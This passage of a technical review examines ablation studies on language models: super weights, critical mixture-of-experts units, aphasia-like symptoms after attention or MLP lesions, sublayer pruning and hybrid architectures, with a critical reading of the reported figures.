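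Earlier work had found that such truncation can make a model drop function words, such as articles and auxiliary verbs, or write incoherently. Merullo and colleagues noticed only two such samples. Given the biblical parable of the merchant, the original model wrote "he had found one pearl of great price", while the truncated model wrote "he a pearl of great price", leaving out the verb. After a line from the witches' chant in *Macbeth*, the truncated model wrote "cauld well" where the original had "cauldron bubble". The model with the curvature edit wrote no broken phrases like these, but on the *Macbeth* prompt it repeated "toil and trouble" until the sample ended.

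Merullo and colleagues point out that the curvature edit leaves each matrix at full rank, whereas truncation reduces the rank, which completely removes the matrix's response to some input directions. This may explain the missing words, but there are only two examples, and the edits were made in different blocks.

### Single MLP weights that the text depends on

In the most extreme case, described in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in the original Llama 7B, in the MLP down matrix of an early block. Perplexity on web text rose from 7.08 to 763.65, and the model wrote gibberish. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent. On one of them, which asks for the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 per cent.

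Size alone does not explain the effect. When Yu and colleagues kept this weight and deleted 7,000 other unusually large ones, some of them larger, average accuracy fell only to 69.2 per cent. They call the critical weight a super weight and found between one and six in each model they list, including models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 families.

A super weight matters because of the activation it multiplies. If neuron k is extremely active and its weight Wⱼₖ to output j is large, their product dominates that output:

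output j ≈ activation k × Wⱼₖ.

The result is a huge number in one entry of the residual stream, which keeps the same size through all later blocks. Deleting the super weight reduced this number by 75 per cent. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the number, the model recovered about 42 per cent of its lost accuracy. More than half of the damage must therefore have another cause, possibly the weight's effect at other token positions.

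Without the super weight, the model favours common words over meaningful ones. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama 7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. After the weight was removed, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. On average over 500 prompts, the removal roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold.

Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in the activations that enter and leave the down matrices, so their search cannot find an equivalent in attention. Qin and colleagues searched more broadly, and the critical neurons they found were also mostly in down matrices. This suggests that the concentration there isn't just a result of where Yu and colleagues looked.

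### Super weights in newer models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, deleting known super weights from five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, yet accuracy on a four-option science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent.

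Subramanian and colleagues also tested five models for which they had no published super weight locations: three from the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 series, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Deleting two weights from each had almost no effect. They suggest that super weights are not universal, but they chose these weights by size rather than by looking for activation spikes. The original experiment had already shown that deleting thousands of very large weights does little harm, so these tests may have missed the critical ones.

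Results from Qin and colleagues make that more likely. Silencing four neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B raised perplexity from 17.74 to about 1.6 million, and silencing four in the 3B version raised it from 13.36 to about 380,000. Each neuron has many weights, so this doesn't prove that either model has a super weight.

Many recent models replace the single MLP in a block with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router selects a few for each token. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of these experts produce the same kind of huge activation. Removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative, raised perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 89.6 to 42.4 per cent. Removing randomly chosen experts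 had almost no effect.

DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, failed more completely with a smaller rise in perplexity. After Su and colleagues removed ten experts, its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.6 to 4.0 per cent, and its score on a coding test from 63.4 per cent to zero. Perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18, a 0.44-nat increase in loss. The three critical experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B also persist through later training. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) identifies the same three in an updated version of the model, where their largest outputs are slightly higher.

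*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) describes an experiment at the company Ceramic that deleted single weights inside experts. Qwen3 was the only model tested that stopped writing coherently, and its critical weights were in the three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. When asked whether to drop out of college, it replied with a long string of "I" and dots. Its score on a sample of 570 MMLU questions stayed above chance because Wesel compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters.

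The garbled samples need some caution because Wesel generated them at a temperature of 2.0, which makes word choice much more random than usual. At normal settings, the damaged model often failed differently, by ending its reply immediately. The other models may have super weights that the search missed, since some activation spikes remained after Wesel deleted every candidate. Wesel suggests that Qwen3's method of distributing tokens among experts makes it more dependent on a few of them, but did not test this.

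Part of the damage may pass through attention. Many heads direct much of their attention to an attention sink, a token that carries little information and is usually the first in the text. Su and colleagues found that removing the critical experts made these sinks collapse, and Wesel saw attention to the first token fall in Qwen3 after deleting single weights. However, Wesel reports that Yu and colleagues regard super weights as unrelated to attention sinks, so the mechanism may vary between models. Pattern-preserving ablation of a super weight could test whether attention is involved. If the text recovered, disrupted attention would be the immediate cause of the breakdown, even though only an MLP weight had been changed.

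## How generated text fails after attention or MLP weights are zeroed

In May 2026, Roll and colleagues damaged the attention and MLP sublayers in the same way in five models of about 1 billion parameters, then scored the text each damaged model wrote. The text failed about equally often after either kind of damage, and the types of failure differed only slightly. These figures give little support to their conclusion that attention damage disproportionately harms fluency.

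### The lesions and the symptoms

Roll and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. They damaged one matrix at a time in every block, at four severities, for a total of 2,528 ablations, which they call lesions. Of the 112,426 scored outputs, 44,527 remained for the main comparison after they removed duplicates.

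*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clinical test and is the source of the prompts and symptoms used here. Only five of the 20 prompts call for connected text, such as a description of a happy childhood memory. The others require the model to choose a word from a list, answer yes or no, or repeat something exactly. The 21 symptoms fall into five categories: semantic (such as unclear meaning), syntactic (such as missing function words), fluency (such as false starts), phonological, and "other", which covers loops, stock phrases and drifting off topic. One output can have several symptoms.

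### Similar totals and slightly different mixtures

At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of outputs after MLP lesions and 56.8 per cent after attention lesions. The averages were 1.45 and 1.35 symptoms per output. The intact models had many of the same symptoms, so these figures do not measure damage from the lesions alone. The table gives the average percentage of connected texts that showed each symptom in a category, with stories told by people with aphasia for comparison.

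| Category | Intact models | Lesioned models | People with aphasia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 4.4 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| Syntactic | 1.1 | 1.3 | 17.7 |
| Fluency | 0.0 | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| Phonological | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Other | 32.3 | 33.4 | 14.2 |

Many of the lesions were mild or in blocks where damage has little effect, so the average lesioned model wrote much like an intact one. Fluency symptoms were rare, but the intact models had almost none, so the lesions must have caused nearly all of them. The high baseline does not bias the comparison between attention and MLP lesions, since both were applied to the same intact models.

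To compare the mixtures, Roll and colleagues subtracted each symptom's rate after attention lesions from its rate after MLP lesions in the same model, block and severity, then averaged over all 360 combinations. With dᵢ for the average difference in symptom i, the distance between the two profiles is

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₂₁²).

The measured distance was 3.73 percentage points. For comparison, the distance would be 5 if two symptoms differed by 3 and 4 points and the others didn't differ. Chance alone would produce some distance, because squared differences can't cancel out, so the researchers also shuffled the matrix names within each combination. Shuffling almost never produced a distance this large (p = 0.0002).

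When Roll and colleagues removed a matrix completely, the distance rose to 8.05 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.45 to 14.46). Complete removal produces only three different lesions per block, because Q and K are interchangeable, V and O are interchangeable, and so are the three MLP matrices. Consistent with this, removing all the gate matrices from the first 13 blocks of Gemma gave the same scores as removing all the up matrices. Lesions to the down matrix caused the most symptoms overall, a difference that can only come from partial lesions.

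The distance between MLP and attention damage was 3.73 points, about the same as the typical change from one severity level to the next. Of the 35 ways to split the seven matrices into groups of three and four, separating MLP from attention gave the largest distance. Moving O to the MLP side gave the second largest, 3.27. The difference between MLP and attention damage is too small to identify the damaged sublayer in a single case. A classifier trained on four models and tested on the fifth was right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

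### Examples of damaged text

The appendix shows outputs from individual lesions. Blocks are numbered from 0. Each lesion removed the whole matrix, except in the "kneec" example, where the severity was 75 per cent.

| Matrix, block | Output | Some of the symptoms marked |
|---|---|---|
| K, 12 | "The boy is pushing the girl", repeated | Loop |
| V, 0 | "I regreted me down left me forgot" | Jargon, invented words, off topic |
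| Gate, 1 | "The following, the, the, the", continuing with "the" | Stock phrase, unclear meaning |
| Gate, 15 | "a 'kneec' is actually a 'kneec'" | Sound-like error, invented word, loop |
| Up, 8 | "She has a thing. The boy has a thing." | Unclear meaning |
| Up, 12 | "I was a little bit of a", repeated | Stock phrase, unclear meaning |

These outputs show that damage to the attention or MLP sublayer can cause endless repetition, but not how common each failure is, because Roll and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The most disordered text in the table came from removing V in the first block, yet none of its marked symptoms were in the fluency category. A reader would hardly call that output fluent, so counting only fluency symptoms misses some of the worst failures.

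### What "phonological" means for text

In speech, a phonological error replaces or rearranges the sounds of a word. A text-only language model builds words from tokens rather than sounds, so here the category covers nonwords, malformed strings and near misses in spelling. In the example above, the prompt asked which object is used for cutting, and "kneec" is probably a failed attempt at "knife". The category also includes *conduite d'approche*, in which a speaker tries several times to say a word and gradually gets closer to it.

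These symptoms are rare and provide little evidence about attention. On average, each appeared in 0.2 per cent of all lesioned outputs, and the "kneec" example came from an MLP lesion.

### Whether attention damage falls on fluency

Roll and colleagues report that MLP damage makes text vague, formulaic or off topic, while attention damage disproportionately impairs phonology and fluency. Their list of the largest differences supports the claim about MLP damage, since all eight symptoms on it were more common after MLP lesions.

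| Symptom | Excess after MLP lesions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 2.72 |
| Off topic | 1.36 |
| Stock phrases | 1.05 |
| False starts | 0.98 |
| Loops | 0.86 |
| Short, simplified sentences | 0.79 |
| Unclear target word | 0.71 |
| Invented words | 0.52 |

Only the differences in unclear meaning and false starts remained statistically significant after correcting for tests of 21 symptoms. False starts are a fluency symptom, so the only significant difference in fluency goes against the claim about attention.

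The distance formula also limits how much the other 13 symptoms can differ. The squares of the eight differences add up to 13.4 and the square of the full distance is 13.9, which leaves about 0.5. None of the remaining symptoms can therefore be more common after attention lesions by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Calculated from the other published figures, they are more common after attention lesions by an average of only about 0.02 points per symptom. Fluency and phonological symptoms may make up a slightly larger share of the symptoms that follow attention lesions, which is perhaps what Roll and colleagues mean.

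Attention damage can ruin a model's text, but in these models it did not do so more often than MLP damage. The results therefore support only a weak form of the common claim that attention damage ruins fluency. Counting loops as failures of fluency doesn't change this, because loops were slightly more common after MLP lesions, although that difference could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for length and variety of vocabulary, loops were instead 1.74 points more common after attention lesions. That result is hard to interpret because repetitive text has little variety by definition, so adjusting for variety removes part of the effect being measured.

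### Depth and instruction tuning

The position of a lesion also affected the symptoms. With at least 75 per cent of a matrix removed, missing word endings and function words peaked in the earliest blocks, and most semantic symptoms peaked in the first half of the model. Phonological and fluency symptoms peaked about 60 per cent of the way through. Roll and colleagues suggest that early blocks may determine meaning and grammar, and later blocks the wording.

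The evidence linking symptoms to particular depths is weakest for fluency. Each symptom was scaled to its own minimum and maximum, so a very rare symptom can show a sharp peak based on few outputs. The fluency symptoms also tended to peak at different depths. The average correlation between their depth profiles was 0.30, compared with 0.23 for pairs of symptoms from different categories and 0.58 for pairs of semantic symptoms.

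Lesions beyond about 70 per cent of the depth had almost no effect on any symptom. The curvature edit of Merullo and colleagues left most sample texts readable, but it changed only blocks just past that point. The text may have stayed readable because the damage was late, not because it was confined to the MLP. Nobody has tested this, and their model was seven times larger than the ones lesioned here.

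Instruction-tuned models had 81 per cent fewer symptoms than their base versions, but the mix of symptoms was similar (correlation 0.86). The simpler explanation for the drop is that base models are trained to continue text and often don't answer a question, so Gemini may mark even their undamaged output as off topic or repetitive. Tuning might also make a model more resistant to damage.

### Larger models

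In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, damaging a matrix produced detectable symptoms only when several blocks were damaged at once. With 25 per cent of the weights zeroed, 41 per cent of outputs looped when the damage was to the MLP gate, compared with 2 per cent when it was to the attention keys (K). Looping after damage to K stayed near baseline until 75 per cent of the weights were zeroed.

These results suggest that MLP damage harms text more than attention damage does, but they cover only a few conditions and compare very unequal numbers of weights. In the first 13 blocks of Gemma 3 1B, for example, the gate matrices hold 103.5 million weights and the K matrices hold 3.8 million.

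In a control experiment on those 13 blocks, removing all the K matrices shortened the average answer by about 90 per cent, while deleting the same number of random weights left its length unchanged. Removing all the gate matrices shortened answers by 96 per cent, often to nothing but punctuation, and deleting as many random weights did not shorten them. Damage to K was therefore far more destructive than its small number of weights would suggest. The comparison depends on what is held equal, because K is robust when 25 per cent of each matrix is removed, but removing whole matrices across many blocks destroys the text whether they are in attention or the MLP.

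In a smaller test, the researchers damaged one block at a time in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and had it choose between paired sentences. Removing 75 per cent of the gate weights in block 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 percentage points on grammar and 30 points on meaning. The same damage to the attention K matrix or the MLP up matrix had almost no effect. Because the gate and up matrices are both part of the MLP, the difference between MLP and attention cannot by itself explain these results.

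### Loops and the choice of decoding

Roll and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This encourages loops, because once a model has repeated a sentence, it often assigns an even higher probability to repeating it again. Most chat systems instead sample from the likely tokens, and some also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already used.

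The researchers tried 25 combinations of sampling temperature and repetition penalty on Gemma. Gate lesions no longer caused loops at a temperature of 0.7 with a penalty of 1.2. They led the model off topic more often than K lesions did in 24 of the 25 combinations, and equally often in the other one. Drift therefore seems to depend less on the sampling settings than looping does.

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling changed the symptoms of attention damage more than those of MLP damage. Under sampling, the symptom profiles of gate and up lesions in the MLP had a cosine similarity of almost 0.7 with their greedy versions, where 1 means the same mixture of symptoms. For K lesions in attention, the similarity was only 0.07, and loops became less common. Some of the repetition that researchers attribute to attention damage may therefore depend on greedy decoding.

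### How reliable the scores are

Only 82 of the 561 texts used to validate Gemini's scoring had ratings from more than one speech-language pathologist, which weakens the validation. The 2025 study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weighted by how often each symptom occurred, kappa was 0.255 between Gemini and the pathologists' majority view, and 0.286 between the pathologists themselves. Gemini agreed with the pathologists nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed.

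Roll and colleagues had other models rescore some of the outputs. Gemma 4 E2B's labels matched Gemini's in 93.6 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.455. Its labels also showed a difference between K and MLP lesions about as large as the one in Gemini's. But the two sets of labels partly conflicted on which symptoms were more common after which lesion, with a cosine similarity of −0.38 between their lists of symptom differences. A Qwen model's labels matched Gemini's hardly more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.026).

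Measures that need no scorer give some independent support to the description of MLP damage as causing drift and repetition. Compared with attention lesions, MLP lesions reduced the share of the prompt's content words that reappeared in the answer by 1.83 percentage points and increased the share of heavily repeated tokens by 1.27 points. No such measure supports the description of attention damage. Because the scorers also conflict, it is more certain that the two mixtures differ than how they differ.

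### Unequal damage

Lesions that remove the same fraction of weights can differ in overall impact. MLP lesions changed the model's internal state about twice as much as K lesions did in Gemma, and about ten times as much in the 3B Qwen model. The symptoms could therefore differ simply because the amount of damage differed.

The results of several checks are evidence against this. When Roll and colleagues compared lesions that left answers of similar length, the distance between the profiles was 3.25 points, and when they compared lesions with similar numbers of symptoms, it was 4.60. For Gemma and Llama, they also paired each MLP lesion with the attention lesion in the same block whose effect on next-token probabilities was closest in size. The median distance within these 96 pairs was 28.3 points.

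That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each profile in a pair comes from a single lesion and 20 prompts. One extra symptom in one answer moves a rate by five points, so two lesions can differ a lot by chance. Another of their checks suggests how much. They damaged the same matrix several times, deleting a different random 75 per cent of its weights each time, and the resulting profiles differed by 13.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 between the profiles of K and MLP lesions. Much of the distance between any two individual lesions is therefore noise, and the best evidence for a difference between the sublayers is still the small average over all 360 combinations.

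### Comparison with human aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort in short, ungrammatical phrases but understand speech fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If the usual expectation about transformers were right, attention damage might resemble Broca's aphasia and MLP damage might resemble Wernicke's.

Roll and colleagues tested the resemblance to aphasia by having Gemini score 6,000 transcripts, 1,000 of them from people without aphasia, from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recorded speech. The human and model profiles were very different. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2 per cent of the transcripts but only 0.3 per cent of the models' outputs, while loops appeared in 10.9 per cent of the transcripts and 43.4 per cent of the outputs. Among the texts that experts had rated, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in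 the human samples, compared with only three in the models'. Fifty of the 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 samples from lesioned models did.

They then compared how each group of speakers and each type of lesion departed from its own average. Broca's aphasia was closest to gate lesions (cosine 0.67) and Wernicke's to lesions of the up matrix (0.59), so both matched MLP damage best. Neither match was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The only significant match was between K lesions and anomic aphasia (0.81), in which the main difficulty is finding words. But healthy speakers were also closest to K lesions (0.70), so even this match may have little to do with aphasia.

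### Studies that report human-like aphasia

Wang and Li (2025), in *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, see closer parallels with aphasia. They damaged a Chinese model that accepts images, had it describe a picture used in clinical tests, and compared its descriptions with those of 51 Mandarin speakers with aphasia. Removing a single block or attention head made the output most similar to Wernicke's aphasia. They also damaged the most influential 1 per cent of weights in each of the model's 224 attention and MLP matrices. When damaged, sixteen of these matrices gave output like Broca's aphasia, five like Wernicke's and three like global aphasia, a severe form that affects all aspects of language.

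Wang and Li conclude that Broca's aphasia is the hardest to reproduce because it took damage to more matrices, 16 in all. That follows if all 16 had to be damaged together. But their description of the method suggests they damaged the matrices one at a time, in which case having 16 that each produced Broca's aphasia would make it the easiest. The similarity scores are also low. BLEU-1, which measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.09 for Wernicke's aphasia and 0.06 for Broca's. In the cases classed as global aphasia, the model produced random symbols, which looks more like a failure to write Chinese characters than a human language disorder.

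Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for distinct aphasia types in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They damaged only MLP neurons or experts in OLMo and its mixture-of-experts relative OLMoE. To choose the units, they trained copies of each model on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and recorded which ones contributed most to that training. They then overwrote those units in the original model with random weights, up to 2 per cent of the total, or about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts.

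The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82 on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, where a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia. Targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage of the same size. When asked how it was today, OLMoE with Broca-linked damage output only "Yes", and OLMo with Wernicke-linked damage output "You are not an AI model." Both still produced sensible answers after random damage.

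These controls show that the choice of units mattered, but not that the models developed two different aphasias, because the main measure is a single severity score. In OLMo, the scores after the two kinds of targeted damage became nearly the same as the lesions grew, and the two sets of neurons had similar profiles on grammar tests. The scores differed more in OLMoE, where Wernicke-linked damage lowered them faster. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that recognised the intended type of aphasia in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, but they applied it to the models trained on aphasic speech, not to the lesioned ones. The selection may also have included some of the few experts on which all text depends, which would explain why targeted damage did more harm than random damage.

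*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reports a related result for a mixture-of-experts model, in which widespread damage to the experts led to deficits like Broca's aphasia and more localised damage led to deficits like Wernicke's. In both expert studies, damage outside attention was enough to produce sparse, halting output as well as fluent nonsense.

The newest evidence for a human-like pattern comes from picture naming, a narrower task. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that damaging a general-purpose model reproduced the errors stroke survivors make when they name pictures, and that particular lesions matched the full error profiles of individual patients. This does not contradict the differences that Roll and colleagues found, because an answer of a word or so is usually too short to show the loops that dominate longer outputs.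 A search over many lesions may also find one that matches a patient's errors even if the model fails for different reasons. Formal paraphasias, in which the speaker says a word that sounds like the right one, were much rarer in the model than in the patients who make them most. Phonological symptoms were similarly rare in the text-only models, perhaps because neither kind of model has to assemble a word from its sounds.

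## Removing whole attention or MLP sublayers from trained models

Researchers who want smaller and faster models have tried deleting entire sublayers from trained ones. Some models can lose half of their attention sublayers and still answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, while removing a few MLPs usually lowers scores more. These results don't rule out that attention damage breaks the text, because the early experiments did not score generated text. A later experiment found that one model wrote nonsense after eight of its attention sublayers were removed, although its multiple-choice scores held up.

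### Choosing which sublayers to delete

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, scored each sublayer by how much it changes the direction of the residual stream:

S = 1 − cos(x, x + f(x)),

where x is the stream entering the sublayer, f(x) is the sublayer's output, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They measured the scores on sample text, then deleted the lowest-scoring sublayers all at once, without retraining.

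Suppose the stream is (10, 0). A sublayer that adds (0, 1) scores 0.005, and one that adds (0, 5) scores 0.106. The rule therefore tends to delete sublayers with small outputs, and attention outputs are often small compared with the stream, as Sonkar and Baraniuk found in RoBERTa-large. But an attention sublayer could have a very low score and still matter, for example if it supplies one crucial word in a long passage.

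The table gives average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Llama 2 13B has 40 blocks and Mistral 7B has 32.

| Removed | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| 4 attention sublayers | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| 8 attention sublayers | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| 4 MLPs | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 8 MLPs | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| 8 whole blocks | 60.7 | 58.6 |

Mistral did worse without eight MLPs than without eight whole blocks, even though each block contains both an MLP and an attention sublayer. The two runs used separate rankings and may have removed different MLPs, so the choice of sublayers matters as well as their number.

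Llama 2 13B averaged 64.9 with half of its attention sublayers removed. Llama 2 70B, which has 80 blocks, scored 73.8 without 32 of its attention sublayers but only 55.7 without 32 of its MLPs. Removing 40 attention sublayers lowered its average by 2.4 points, and removing 48 lowered it to 66.9.

He and colleagues also ranked attention sublayers and MLPs in a single list, making this a full all-layer ablation. The procedure removed only attention sublayers until it had made more than 14 deletions in Mistral and 18 in Llama 2 13B. Random deletion of individual weights, by contrast, mostly affects the MLPs. Ablations that can change any matrix can therefore cause very different damage, depending on the selection rule and the unit deleted.

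Other studies found similar robustness with other models and selection methods. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports a 1.8 per cent loss in average performance after removing a third of the attention sublayers from Llama 2 13B. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) removed 12 of the 32 attention sublayers in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model kept over 95 per cent of its performance on multiple-choice tests. *Hopscotch* (2025), which learns to rescale the outputs of the remaining sublayers, skipped up to seven attention sublayers in instruction-tuned models, with an average performance drop of less than 3 per cent.

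### Generated text after sublayer removal

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the deletions on the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and added tests in which the model has to write its answer.

| Test | Intact | Without 8 attention sublayers | Without 8 MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Five fixed-choice tests, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
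| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Five generation tests, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

Removing attention sublayers did not lower the fixed-choice average but cut the generation score by about 40 per cent. Removing MLPs eliminated almost all of the generation score. In the last column, the model could still pick the right option on MMLU nearly as often as before, but it could hardly ever produce a short factual answer itself. The fixed-choice average probably understates the MLP damage, since it leaves out HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. In the 2024 experiment, removing eight MLPs from the base version of Mistral lowered its HellaSwag accuracy from 83.2 to 33.6 per cent.

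The table also compares removals of unequal size. Eight of Mistral's MLPs hold about 1.4 billion weights, while eight attention sublayers hold about 0.3 billion, or about as many as two MLPs. The results show that removing an MLP does more harm than removing an attention sublayer, but not that it does more harm per weight.

These generation scores measure correct answers, not fluency, but sample outputs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give some idea of how fluent the text was. Asked to add the clips that Natalia sold in April and May, the model still solved the problem after losing four sublayers of either kind. Without eight attention sublayers, it began to define the number of clips, then produced stray capital letters and long strings of digits. Without eight MLPs, it began a sentence about adding, then repeated "and your".

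He and colleagues report that Qwen without those eight attention sublayers performed about as well as the intact model on tests that don't require writing. People expect this pattern from attention damage, where the generated text breaks down but the model can still recognise a right answer. But MLP damage also broke the text, and in Mistral it lowered the generation scores much more than attention damage did. The samples are all answers to one question, so they can't show whether attention damage usually produces random characters and MLP damage usually produces loops.

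### Why writing fails when multiple choice survives

He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the softmax that turns the model's logits into probabilities. If an ablation changes the logit of token i by a small amount Δzᵢ, then

KL ≈ Var(Δz) / 2T².

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far the damaged model's probabilities are from the intact model's. T is the sampling temperature, and the variance gives more weight to tokens that were likely under the intact model. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of one half and T is 1. Raising one logit by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 gives a variance of 0.25 and a divergence of about 0.125 nats. Raising both by 0.5 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

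In the study's multiple-choice examples, the answer letters were mostly unlikely tokens, and the ablation usually left their ranking unchanged even when it greatly altered the probabilities of the top tokens. Generating text, however, requires choosing from the entire vocabulary at every step. The pruned Qwen's predictions were closest to the intact model's at the first generated token, when both had read the same prompt, and diverged further once the models were continuing different text.

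The feedback from earlier mistakes is the more convincing part of this explanation. Softmax preserves the ranking of the tokens, so it cannot change what a model writes if the model always picks the most probable token. In that case, the damage must already be in the logits. The researchers found that the logits before and after pruning had a high cosine similarity, but that measure can stay high even when the top two tokens swap places.

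### Single blocks that mathematics depends on

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, zeroed all the attention and MLP weights of one block at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They tested the base version of each model and three versions that had been trained further in different ways. On GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems, the most important blocks were 15 and 18 in Llama and 23 in Qwen, counting from 0. Removing a critical block typically lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent. The same blocks mattered in the base models and in most of the further-trained versions, which suggests that they acquired this role before the further training.

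Factual recall showed no such concentration, with the largest drops on TriviaQA only 10 to 30 per cent. If the MLPs store the facts, no single block's MLP can be essential for recalling most of them.

One reason for the contrast may be that a word problem takes several steps, while a trivia question may need just one. If a damaged model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it will complete only about 26 per cent of six-step solutions without a mistake. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, using 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, for which the model only had to predict a single digit. Removing certain blocks near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still lowered accuracy substantially, so at least part of the loss is in arithmetic itself.

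The text usually stayed readable. One problem from Nepal and colleagues asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without block 23, Qwen correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and set up the division 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300, then wrongly converted this to 30 hours. Without block 15, Llama wrote that 20/8 is 4 and that 480/60 is 96. Like the model that Merullo and colleagues edited, both wrote orderly solutions with arithmetic errors.

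Shrestha and colleagues checked this more systematically by measuring how often four-token sequences recurred in the output. The text from Qwen and Llama remained largely intact near the blocks whose removal caused the sharpest drops in mathematics and coding. When they removed block 24 from Mistral, repetition rose sharply but task scores did not fall, because the model gave a valid answer and then kept rambling.

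Further training recovered only part of the lost accuracy. After removing a quarter of Llama's blocks, the researchers trained the remaining model on GSM8K solutions generated by the intact one. Accuracy rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent for the intact model. These results do not show whether the training restored damaged procedures or taught the model new ones.

### Separating the two sublayers within a critical block

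Removing a whole transformer block cannot show which sublayer caused a drop in accuracy, because the same drop could come from removing the attention sublayer alone, the MLP sublayer alone, or only both together.

Nepal and colleagues removed each sublayer separately from the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. In Llama's block 18, removing the MLP did almost as much damage as removing the whole block, while removing attention had little effect. In Llama's block 15 and Qwen's block 23, both sublayers contributed. Two blocks of the same model can thus depend on different sublayers for the same task.

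Removing block 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two blocks from Llama, also left the models unable to produce coherent text. Removing only the MLP from one early block of each model caused complete failure on mathematics, while removing only attention from the same block did less harm. This agrees with the evidence that critical neurons and super weights are mostly in the MLPs of early blocks.

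### Hybrid models with two ways to mix positions

Linear attention and state-space models (SSMs) also move information between positions, but unlike the softmax attention described so far, they keep a running summary of fixed size and update it at each token. Hybrid models combine softmax attention with one of these alternatives, so researchers can remove either one and leave the other in place.

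Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this with two small hybrid models. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 blocks, 18 with linear attention and six with softmax attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, each with an SSM and softmax attention running in parallel. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Removed | Perplexity | Multiple of intact value |
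|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 7.6 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 linear-attention blocks | 268,337 | 35,200 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 softmax-attention blocks | 625 | 82 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 5.6 | 1 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | SSM in every block | 295 | 53 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Softmax attention in every block | 17.7 | 3.2 |

The huge Qwen3.5 figures don't isolate the effect of mixing because the researchers skipped whole blocks. The linear-attention run also removed 18 of the model's 24 MLPs and the softmax run removed the other six, so the two runs deleted very different shares of the model.

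Falcon provides the cleaner test because its MLPs stayed in place. Removing softmax attention from all 36 blocks raised the loss by 1.15 nats, while removing the SSM raised it by 3.96. The model could therefore still predict ordinary text moderately well without softmax attention, as long as the SSM carried information between positions. No run removed both components, but the model could then base each prediction only on the current token, because nothing else in the architecture mixes information between positions.

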